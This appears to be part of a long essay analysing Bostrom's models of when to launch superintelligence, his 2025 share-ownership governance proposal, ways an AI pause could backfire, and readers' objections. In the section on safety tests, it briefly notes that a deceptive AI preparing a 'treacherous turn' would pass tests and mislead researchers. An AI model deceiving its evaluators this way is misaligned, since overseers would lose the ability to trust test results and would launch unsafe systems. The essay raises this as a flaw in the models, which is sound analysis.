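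If the launch has probability x of immediately killing everyone, launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The same rule applied to the choice between a solved world and no superintelligence, where the highest acceptable risk was 1 − 1/V. Here V is 35, because 1,400 is 35 times 40.

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing, the threshold drops to 33%. So the 97% figure depends mostly on a cure for ageing. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents or copy people's minds onto computers and keep backups.

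Even if the inputs are right, the calculation doesn't justify launching at a 96% risk, because in reality people could wait until the risk is lower. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that a launch would increase life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, and it ignores many other things that matter.

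### How long to wait

The next model lets people choose a launch date. While they wait, a fraction m₀ = 1/40 of them die each year. After a successful launch the death rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. P(doom) starts at p₀, and each year safety work removes a fraction g of whatever risk remains. If g is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two. After t years,

P(doom) = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

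A person's life expectancy, if the launch comes after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Bostrom finds the best date with calculus, but the reasoning is easy to follow without it. Consider waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, the chance of a successful launch rises by r × P(doom), and each unit of that chance is worth 1/m₁ years. People also get to live through the wait itself. Against this, they have a chance m₀ of dying first, and so of losing a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − P(doom). The gain and the loss balance when

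r × P(doom) + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − P(doom)), so P(doom) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

People should launch once P(doom) falls below this threshold. If it is already below, they should launch at once. Otherwise,

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.105, the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. In the model, 21% of the people now alive die during the wait. But a person's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it is 64%, compared with 50% for launching now, and life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910.

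If the risk starts at 20% instead, it is already close to the threshold, and the best delay is about eight months. The exact delay has little effect on life expectancy. Waiting eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting five years would shorten it by only about 2% while cutting the risk of extinction at launch to 12%. Someone who cares even a little about future generations therefore has good reason to wait longer than the formula's best delay.

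If the risk of extinction starts at 50% but safety work removes only 1% of it a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting loses more life expectancy than it gains. One year of waiting lowers the risk only from 50% to 49.5%, which adds 0.005 × 1,400 = 7 years to people's life expectancy, plus the year they live through while waiting. But they also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing a 50% chance of 1,400 years, which subtracts 17.5 years. Waiting longer doesn't help, since halving the risk would take 69 years, and by then 82% of the people now alive would be dead. If safety work removed 10% of the risk a year, the first year of waiting would add 70 years and still subtract only 17.5.

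This result depends on counting only existing people. On the impersonal view, 69 years would be a small price for halving the risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once P(doom) is below | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
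| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. One commenter recalculated the figure and found it should be 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

The delays are longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If it is fast, the risk soon falls to an acceptable level, and if it is slow enough, waiting achieves too little. If the starting risk is 50%, waiting is worthwhile only when safety work removes more than about 2.3% of the remaining risk each year. That threshold rises to about 9% if the starting risk is 20%, and to about 37% if it is 5%. Two people with the same values and the same estimate of today's risk can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they expect different rates of progress. Bostrom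 tries many rates but gives no evidence for any of them.

### A death rate that is too high

The model's death rate makes the delays look shorter than they should. It has 2.5% of people dying each year, more than three times the real rate of roughly 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day. The model uses the higher rate because it gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, which must be 2.5% a year for people to live another 40 years on average. In reality, most people alive today are fairly young and will die later.

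This matters because the harm from waiting one more year depends on how many people die in that year. Suppose 1% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's 2014 endnote, a figure that leaves some room for today's population growing older. With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold falls from 19% to 8%. The best delay rises from eight months to more than eight years for a starting risk of 20%, and from about nine years to seventeen for a starting risk of 50%. The correction makes less difference when safety progress is fast. Bostrom's conclusion that people should rarely wait for many decades mostly holds, but some delays of a few months become delays of several years.

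### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds several complications, one at a time. The table shows how they affect the three cases above. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows before it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
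| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| People are moderately averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 present years, and an expected 40 is worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers much less benefit, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, which is fair if safety progress is at least moderate. But when progress is only 1% a year, an ordinary discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With no progress and a 50% risk, it changes the best choice from launching to never launching.

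A better life after launch shortens the delay again, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, people should wait if the risk is above 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good, because waiting makes them more likely to get that life. How good it would be therefore matters a great deal in choosing between launching now and never launching, but much less in choosing between launching now and in a few years.

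If life after launch is good enough, discounting can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people dislike waiting for that life. With a 50% risk, 10% progress and a life twice as good, the best delay falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 5.7 years at 5%. If life is longer but no better, the delay rises from 10.4 years to 12.5.

The last row of the table accounts for most people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He uses a standard formula in which the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74. The exponent comes from studies of how people value length of life. Someone with these preferences would take the bet only if the chance of heads were at least 60%. This mild risk aversion lengthens the delays, but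 not drastically. However, the studies concerned human lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would value the thousandth year in the same way.

### People who cannot wait

These figures are averages, and the same formula gives very different answers for different people. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% safety progress, someone with a life expectancy of 10 more years should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 should want to wait nearly thirteen years. People whose lives are bad also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people should.

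Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch. He considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, who have time to wait. He replies that people in poor countries also die younger, and on average still have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

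The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and would gain little from living longer. On that view, the young rather than the old are at risk of missing out, and the best launch date would be significantly later. He rejects this view because people's low opinion of life after seventy may reflect illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence of how much anyone would gain from living for centuries.

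He does not quantify the effect of this extra weight. He also notes that an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he expects such concerns to roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The model so far assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more elaborate version. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready, and until then researchers can study only weaker systems. In Phase 2 they have the real system but have not yet deployed it widely. He expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a safety windfall, because researchers can test the system, adjust it and use it to help with their work. They soon solve the easiest problems, and progress slows again.

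In his main scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, for example, the first 1.3 years cut it to 26%, and the next five years at 5% cut it only to 20%.

A pause is therefore most valuable just after AGI becomes ready. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause for eight scenarios and seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%. If AGI is ready now, the best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. The longest of the 56 pauses is 6.3 years. These lengths largely reflect Bostrom's assumptions, since 32 of the 56 pauses end exactly when he assumes safety progress slows down. If the windfall lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the pauses would probably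 be longer.

He then asks what people should do if they could also make AGI arrive sooner. The table lists some of the resulting launch dates, counted from today.

| When AGI arrives by default | Starting risk | Best launch if nobody can hurry AGI | Best launch if people can hurry AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 5 years, with 10% safety progress until then | 20% | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |
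| In 5 years, with 10% safety progress until then | 50% | 6.3 years | 4.1 years |
| In 5 years, with 10% safety progress until then | 80% | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |
| In 20 years, with 5% safety progress until then | 50% | 20.9 years | 1.3 years |

In many cases the best plan is to get AGI as early as possible and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the starting risk is 80% and AGI is five years away, the slower safety progress made before AGI is still worth waiting for.

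The last row of the table shows how much this advice can raise the risk. The risk at launch is about 10% if AGI arrives in twenty years and people then pause for eleven months, but about 26% if they build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The second plan scores better in the model because so many of the people now alive would die during the twenty years.

The advice to hurry has weaker support than the advice to pause. In the model, researchers get the same windfall from the finished system whether they have prepared for twenty years or not at all. But they might well learn what to look for in the finished system by spending years on weaker ones. Hurrying might also leave rival developers closer together, so that none of them could pause without falling behind. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the date of AGI by much, since it depends on technical difficulty and competition. He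 thinks small changes to the pause matter more. He also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### If people start dying more, or less

The best length of pause also depends on death rates once AGI is near. Bostrom thinks these are more likely to rise sharply than to fall sharply, because AI systems might by then help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, while new medicines have to go through long trials. Doubling the death rate usually shortens the best pause only modestly, although in one scenario with a starting risk of 99% it cuts the pause from 5.7 years to 1.3.

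A cure for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would justify a longer wait. If AGI is ready now, the starting risk is 50%, and the death rate has already fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause is 6.3 years at a discount rate of 3% and 14.9 years at 1.5%. With a starting risk of 99%, these rise to 26 and 43 years. Bostrom suggests that even before a cure arrived, people might prefer to launch in fifty years if they were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, since most of them could expect to be alive to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely ordinary medicine is to make such progress.

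### What safety tests add

These models assume that people know how dangerous the system is, but Bostrom also considers a version in which they don't. When AGI is ready, P(doom) could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe, for example, fails the test 30% of the time. After each result, developers revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

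By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. They then launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because existing people gain more from launching two years sooner than from the extra safety.

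The gains from testing are small, partly because Bostrom made the tests crude. More seriously, the model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. An AI preparing the treacherous turn he described in *Superintelligence* would pass, and developers who relied on the results would launch too early. The safety windfall has a similar problem, because it assumes that researchers can learn a great deal by examining a system that may be trying to mislead them. Bostrom may now think such deception is less likely or easier to detect, but he does not discuss it in the paper.

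### The risk he would accept and the risk he expects

Bostrom works through starting risks from 1% to 99%. He remarks that some of the extreme values may be unrealistic but never gives his own estimate of the danger, so the paper doesn't show whether that estimate has risen or fallen since 2014.

In the model, the level of risk that a person with these values should tolerate depends on how fast safety work reduces it. On the simplest version, someone who counts only existing people should launch once the risk falls to 19% if safety work removes a tenth of it each year, but should wait until it falls to 3.4% if safety work removes half. Someone who accepts the higher figure is pessimistic about how fast the danger would shrink, and may still think it very large.

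In the paper, P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction, not the probability that people fail to align it. Bostrom writes that the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence may be greater than his P(doom) thresholds, and plausibly as high as 100%, since "it is far from certain" that such a system would kill everyone. This is the closest he comes in the paper to judging how dangerous AI is. It doesn't seem to be a change of mind, because in 2014 he said only that extinction could easily follow.

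## 2025 and 2026: which limits on AI he accepts and which he fears

Bostrom's views on regulation are clearest in a 2025 working paper and in the policy discussion near the end of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In both, he leaves governments considerable power to stop a dangerous AI system. He worries mainly about governments taking over AI development and about halts that nobody has a strong reason to end.

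### Shares in AGI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies should develop AGI, that people and governments anywhere should be able to buy shares in them, and that the host government should regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. In a preamble for LessWrong, he called this model "basically the status quo" and said he was offering it for comparison with other plans, not out of strong conviction. He is just as mild in the summary on his own site, where he writes that having market-traded companies develop AI "has something to be said for it" (Longterm Wiki, *Nick Bostrom's Homepage*, as the site stood in March 2026).

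His fullest example is a single American company, AGI Corp. Any one foreign country and its citizens might own up to 20% of it. Shares would carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might go only to citizens of countries that had accepted a common framework for responsible AI, with some of the most powerful reserved for founders. The company would keep some of its data centres abroad, where the American government could not easily seize them. Bostrom also suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries, so that enough of them acting together could shut down the data centres if the United States broke its promises.

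He gives several reasons for this design. Property law is old and well tested, unlike an institution invented for AGI. Influential people in many countries would own part of the company and so have a reason to protect it. Rival states would gain something from an American success, so they might be a little less desperate to win a race. Bostrom expects little from this last effect, and says shares alone would certainly not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today.

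### What governments could still forbid

Under this model the American government could block the company from developing or selling a product, and could insist on vetting its technical staff to guard against spies. It could also shut down work on more advanced models until the company met certain safety and security standards. This would effectively be a pause, and Bostrom includes it without complaint. In return, the government would give up the option to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

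He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a fast takeoff, since officials need time to draft and adopt rules. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field using their judgement. He suggests that people who want effective oversight could place government representatives inside the AI company, set up a board to monitor it continuously, or form a public-private partnership. This would be much closer supervision than AI companies had in 2025. He leaves the content of the safety rules to others.

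He does not address a weakness in this design. He wants politicians and wealthy investors to own shares so that they will resist confiscation, but they would also have a reason to resist a long safety shutdown, because it would cost them a great deal of money. To an investor, a five-year ban on developing a company's main product would look much like confiscation.

### Compared with a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat

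Some people want the United States to run AGI development itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Bostrom objects that this would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and could distribute stakes in AGI less equally than shareholder ownership, even though an elected government would be in charge. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

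This argument is reasonable about profits but weaker about control. If founders own 1% of AGI Corp in thousand-vote shares and everyone else owns one-vote shares, the founders have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the vote numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but he also discusses special share classes as a way for founders to keep a large degree of control.

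Bostrom's better argument against a state project is that a secret one might help a few people stage a coup, because AGI could automate policing, propaganda and much of the military. Only a handful of members of Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. Bostrom thinks it would be safer for a company and a government to each have some power over AGI.

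He also considers a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. It would need large sums from governments and might take years to set up. It would also have trouble keeping secrets, particularly if it recruited staff from all over the world. CERN doesn't have this problem, because nobody can do much harm with stolen particle physics results.

The closest rival to his model is Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network. Its member countries were shareholders, with votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on this precedent. According to the paper, most of the gains would come from giving one international project a monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

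Bostrom answers that an Intelsat for AGI would not have a monopoly unless states separately agreed to close all other AGI projects. The original Intelsat had no monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a competitor, Intersputnik. He adds that if states became willing to close their own projects, they might do so for a company as readily as for a consortium, though he admits they might not. He seems right to admit this, since China would surely find it easier to give up its own laboratories for a project it helped to govern than for a company under American law that paid most of its taxes to Washington.

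### How a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Most of them fall into a few groups:

- **Bad timing.** A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse a later one that would have helped. Or nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warning lose their credibility.
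- **Bad rules.** Companies spend their effort on paperwork that slows useful products and leaves the serious risks alone.
- **Displacement.** Work continues in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military programmes that are exempt from the pause.
- **Conflict.** Talk of a pause convinces governments that AI is strategically vital, or they sign a treaty and then cheat or accuse one another of cheating.
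- **Enforcement.** The authorities need strong powers to stop AI development, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- **Rebound.** Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends.
- **Permanence.** A brief moratorium turns into a ban that never ends.

He also mentions recession, political extremism, AI companies uniting to play down the risks, and longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. Five of the fourteen could result from campaigning for a pause, even if no pause happened. Bostrom grants that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative. But he calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", and gives no probability for any of them.

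The items should not simply be added together, because some rule out others or make them less likely. An explosive rebound requires the pause to end, so it cannot follow a permanent ban. If people conclude that the first pause was pointless and refuse another, permanent stagnation becomes less likely.

### How "not today" could last for ever

Bostrom explains in a footnote how people could extend a pause indefinitely without ever deciding to make it permanent. They often give far more weight to what happens now than to what happens slightly later. For example, a swimmer who has firmly decided to swim still hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this. When the launch date for superintelligence arrives, people might similarly think "not today", choose a new date, and think the same again when it comes.

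As an invented example, suppose that launching brings immediate harm of 6, in fear and upheaval, and later benefits of 10, and that people give everything in the future half the weight of the present. Launching today is worth −6 + 5, or −1. Launching next year is worth half of (−6 + 10), or +2, so they sincerely plan to launch then. A year later, launching immediately is again worth −1, so they put it off again.

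The same thing could happen among people who are entirely consistent. If those in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few decades. By the time the wait is over, other people of the same age have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom's 2014 endnote describes a similar case, in which a population votes every year to postpone.

His own formula suggests that such turnover would usually delay AI for a very long time, but not forever. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50%, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the people in charge always have a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year, about that of a 40-year-old. They would launch the AI after 35 years, when the risk had fallen to 1.2%. They would wait forever only if their chance of dying were already as low as superintelligence could make it.

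Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. When several developers can launch, the delay lasts only while all of them choose to wait. If each of five developers independently had a 90% chance of waiting in any given year, the chance that all five were still waiting after ten years would be about 0.5%. A single developer with the same yearly odds would have a 35% chance of still waiting. He therefore worries more about a world with one dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date.

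This creates a difficulty for Bostrom's 2025 proposal, which does not say whether it would be better for one company or several to develop AGI. In his account, a single company would have room to slow down for safety, but nobody could force it to finish, while several companies would end any delay, perhaps too soon.

### Three ways to pause

The same trade-off runs through his comparison of three ways to bring a pause about.

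| Who pauses | How long it could last | Who enforces it | Risk of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | Until a rival catches up | Nobody | Low |
| One government, through a moratorium | Longer, and perhaps too long | National authorities | Higher, especially if hostility to AI brought it about |
| Many governments, through a treaty | As long as the treaty holds | A global system of verification | Highest if enforcement is tight |

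Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, as he did in his draft on the cosmic host. In early 2026, however, he thought it unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months. If the case for caution were very strong, the second-place company might agree to stop too, perhaps with some government encouragement. That would allow more time, until a third company caught up.

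Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence. He says that letting companies develop and deploy AGI once they meet safety standards might be "theoretically superior" to an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. Yet in his 2025 paper the government's power to halt development depends on standards of this kind, so he seems to accept them in principle.

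A treaty to pause AI poses a dilemma for Bostrom. Strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, so no outside competitor could end the ban, and the enforcement system might itself become oppressive. With loose enforcement, development would continue in secret programmes and in the countries least willing to cooperate. A treaty without military exemptions would at least keep a pause from pushing AI into the armed forces.

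He is more favorable to a narrower agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, neither could stop alone without falling behind. Both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. The agreed end date would limit the length of the pause, as competition does when a single company pauses, though the two governments could extend it.

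### Testing the list

Bostrom offers no historical cases to support his fourteen items, but some exist. His fear of cheating is well founded, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

Some temporary halts have ended quickly, while others have lasted. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year they replaced the halt with safety guidelines. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. The pause is still in force, although Norway, Iceland and Japan hunt whales outside it. A temporary halt can evidently last for decades once the public supports it, as Bostrom fears, but the whaling pause has never bound every country.

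Events since 2023 count against another item on the list. AI companies ignored the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and no catastrophe followed, which according to the list could have discredited later warnings. But by the second half of 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading developer, so at least one major AI company was not playing down the danger.

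People disagreed about whether a pause in late 2026 would come too early. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Whether a pause would be too early depends partly on who is right, since one that is premature on Erdil's forecast could be one of the last useful ones on Kokotajlo's.

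Several of the other harms could also come from not pausing. In his 2025 paper, Bostrom expects governments to want the most capable AI for national security and rival states to keep building their own. He also thinks AGI could make coups easier and that the public may blame AI companies for massive job losses. He doesn't tie any of these predictions to a pause. A pause might make militarisation, rivalry or political extremism worse, but one would have to show that it made them worse than uninterrupted development would. The tools of a totalitarian state could also improve without a pause, because the AI surveillance he described to Read in 2023 gets better as AI does.

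Bostrom fears that a pause would give the lead to less scrupulous developers, but Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports an argument that this could also happen without a pause. Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants AI companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.

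According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the pause should continue until both security and alignment are good enough to go on. Outsiders could test a data centre's security by trying to break into it. Nobody has an equally clear test for alignment, so the alignment requirement could prolong a pause indefinitely, as the standard in the 2023 open letter could have.

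*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by wolajacy (2026), describes another way a pause could become permanent. It argues that rapid progress in AI depends on investors' confidence, which would be hard to restore after a pause. The post cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as evidence that investors are easily frightened. Because a loss of confidence requires no stigma, surveillance or treaty, it is a more plausible way for AI to slow down for many years than a worldwide ban. It is less convincing as a way for AI to stop for good, because investors have abandoned AI before and come back, and wolajacy accepts that computer chips would go on improving. The argument also conflicts with Bostrom's fear of a rebound, which would be smaller if the money for new hardware ran out.

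### Pacing the frontier

"Pacing" became the usual word for what Amodei and others wanted, and it suggested something milder than a halt. Amodei promised that progress would "still seem fast" and said that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. With the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", Rao (2026) defended the policy on behalf of people who want AI quickly, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

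Bostrom had expressed a similar preference that July. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports that he said a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, though he doubted that companies could manage one voluntarily. In a November interview with the venture-capital firm a16z, he supported pacing frontier AI development but feared that restraints would become entrenched.

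His support for pacing is harder to reconcile with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which advises reaching AGI quickly and pausing afterwards, because pacing also slows the approach to AGI. The two positions are consistent if he thought that the AI of late 2026 was already close to the critical stage, where he expects extra time to do the most good. If AGI was still many years away, pacing would be the kind of early slowdown that is usually a loss in his model.

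His fear of entrenchment also applies more to some forms of pacing than to others. Companies that slow down under a voluntary agreement will probably speed up again as soon as one of them breaks it, whereas a law stays in force until a legislature repeals it or it expires.

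## Objections to the 2026 paper and Bostrom's replies

Much of the detailed criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* came from readers of LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper and replied to several of them. These readers objected to what he chose to count and to the lessons they expected people to draw from the result, but few disputed his algebra.

### Counting only people alive today

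Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the paper's moral standard determined the answer before any calculation. He argued that if only people already alive count, and only superintelligence can make them live for centuries, it follows that humanity should take enormous risks to build it. He called the standard "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. By the same standard, he said, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality.

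Bostrom's simplest calculation does imply this. A generation with 40 years left to live would have gained, on average, from a gamble with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 97% chance of human extinction. If any past generation had taken that gamble, we would probably not be here.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible view, or be represented by one group of delegates in the moral parliament he imagines when he is unsure which moral theory is right. He had done the same for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* and other papers, and he asked whether Habryka would condemn those too.

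He also argued that the impersonal view is even further from how societies make decisions. Governments spend much more on amenities for today's citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and often leave large debts to their successors. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from caring nothing about them. He imagined telling a politician that everyone would become infertile but live happily until death. He thought practically any politician would call that a catastrophe, although by Bostrom's standard it is hardly a loss. The example is good because nobody in it dies early. Bostrom is right that governments favor the living, but his calculations give future people no weight at all, which is a much stronger assumption.

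One reader who sided with Bostrom cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when simply asked about it. But more did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, so the survey is weak support for ignoring the future.

Habryka's complaint about the presentation is harder to answer. Bostrom writes in his conclusions that "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence is surgery, but he doesn't add that this holds only on one moral view. Bostrom pointed out that his subtitle mentions "existing people". Habryka replied that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the subtitle that the calculations assume they don't. Another reader joked that one faction of Bostrom's moral parliament seemed to have staged a coup, since the other delegates would have insisted on a few more sentences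 of warning.

### Giving up a tenth of life expectancy

One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic timing model to see how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their maximum life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, people who accepted a drop in life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years would wait 11 years instead of eight months. An immediate launch was no longer best in any of Bostrom's cases. Every launch came at least four years later, and many delays were between 10 and 20 years.

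The same method shows how much safety people get in return.

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Delay for self-interested people | Risk at launch | Delay if they give up 10% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 19% | 11 years | 6% |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 19% | 19.6 years | 6% |
| 50% risk, 1% progress | None | 50% | 7.4 years | 46% |

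In the first two cases, people give up a tenth of a very long life and cut the chance of extinction by two-thirds. In the third, they make the same sacrifice for almost no benefit. The reader admitted that the method was crude. Its main fault is that it fixes the sacrifice in advance, regardless of the benefit.

A better method is to put a value on survival and use the model to calculate the best delay. If someone cares as much about humanity surviving the launch as about gaining 1,400 years of life, the best delay in the first case rises from eight months to about seven years. Both methods suggest that Bostrom's shortest delays depend on people caring almost nothing about what happens after them. He did not reply to this reader, but he had said at the top of his post that the analysis left out important factors.

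### What existing people want

The paper's model counts only the length and quality of living people's own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that this leaves out much of what matters even to them. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom answered that he had discussed concern for relatives and expected it to roughly cancel out between old and young. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand, by explaining it better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds, and noted that most technology is already a black box to most people. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

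That last answer is weak. A standard that counts only existing people can include a living woman's hope that humanity will outlast her, because that hope is one of her own preferences. The standard excludes it only if it also disregards what people want and measures only how well their own lives go.

Two readers pointed out that many people distrust the pursuit of immortality and that societies give it no priority, and one asked which version of the model would represent this attitude. Bostrom did not reply, but the answer follows from his formula. If someone places no value on extra years, and life after the launch is no better than before, no risk of extinction is acceptable. If life is no longer but twice as good, the highest acceptable risk is 50%. Bostrom's best evidence against taking this attitude at face value is the study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up very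 little of their remaining time for better health. People may value extra years more when they have few left.

### Consent and deniability

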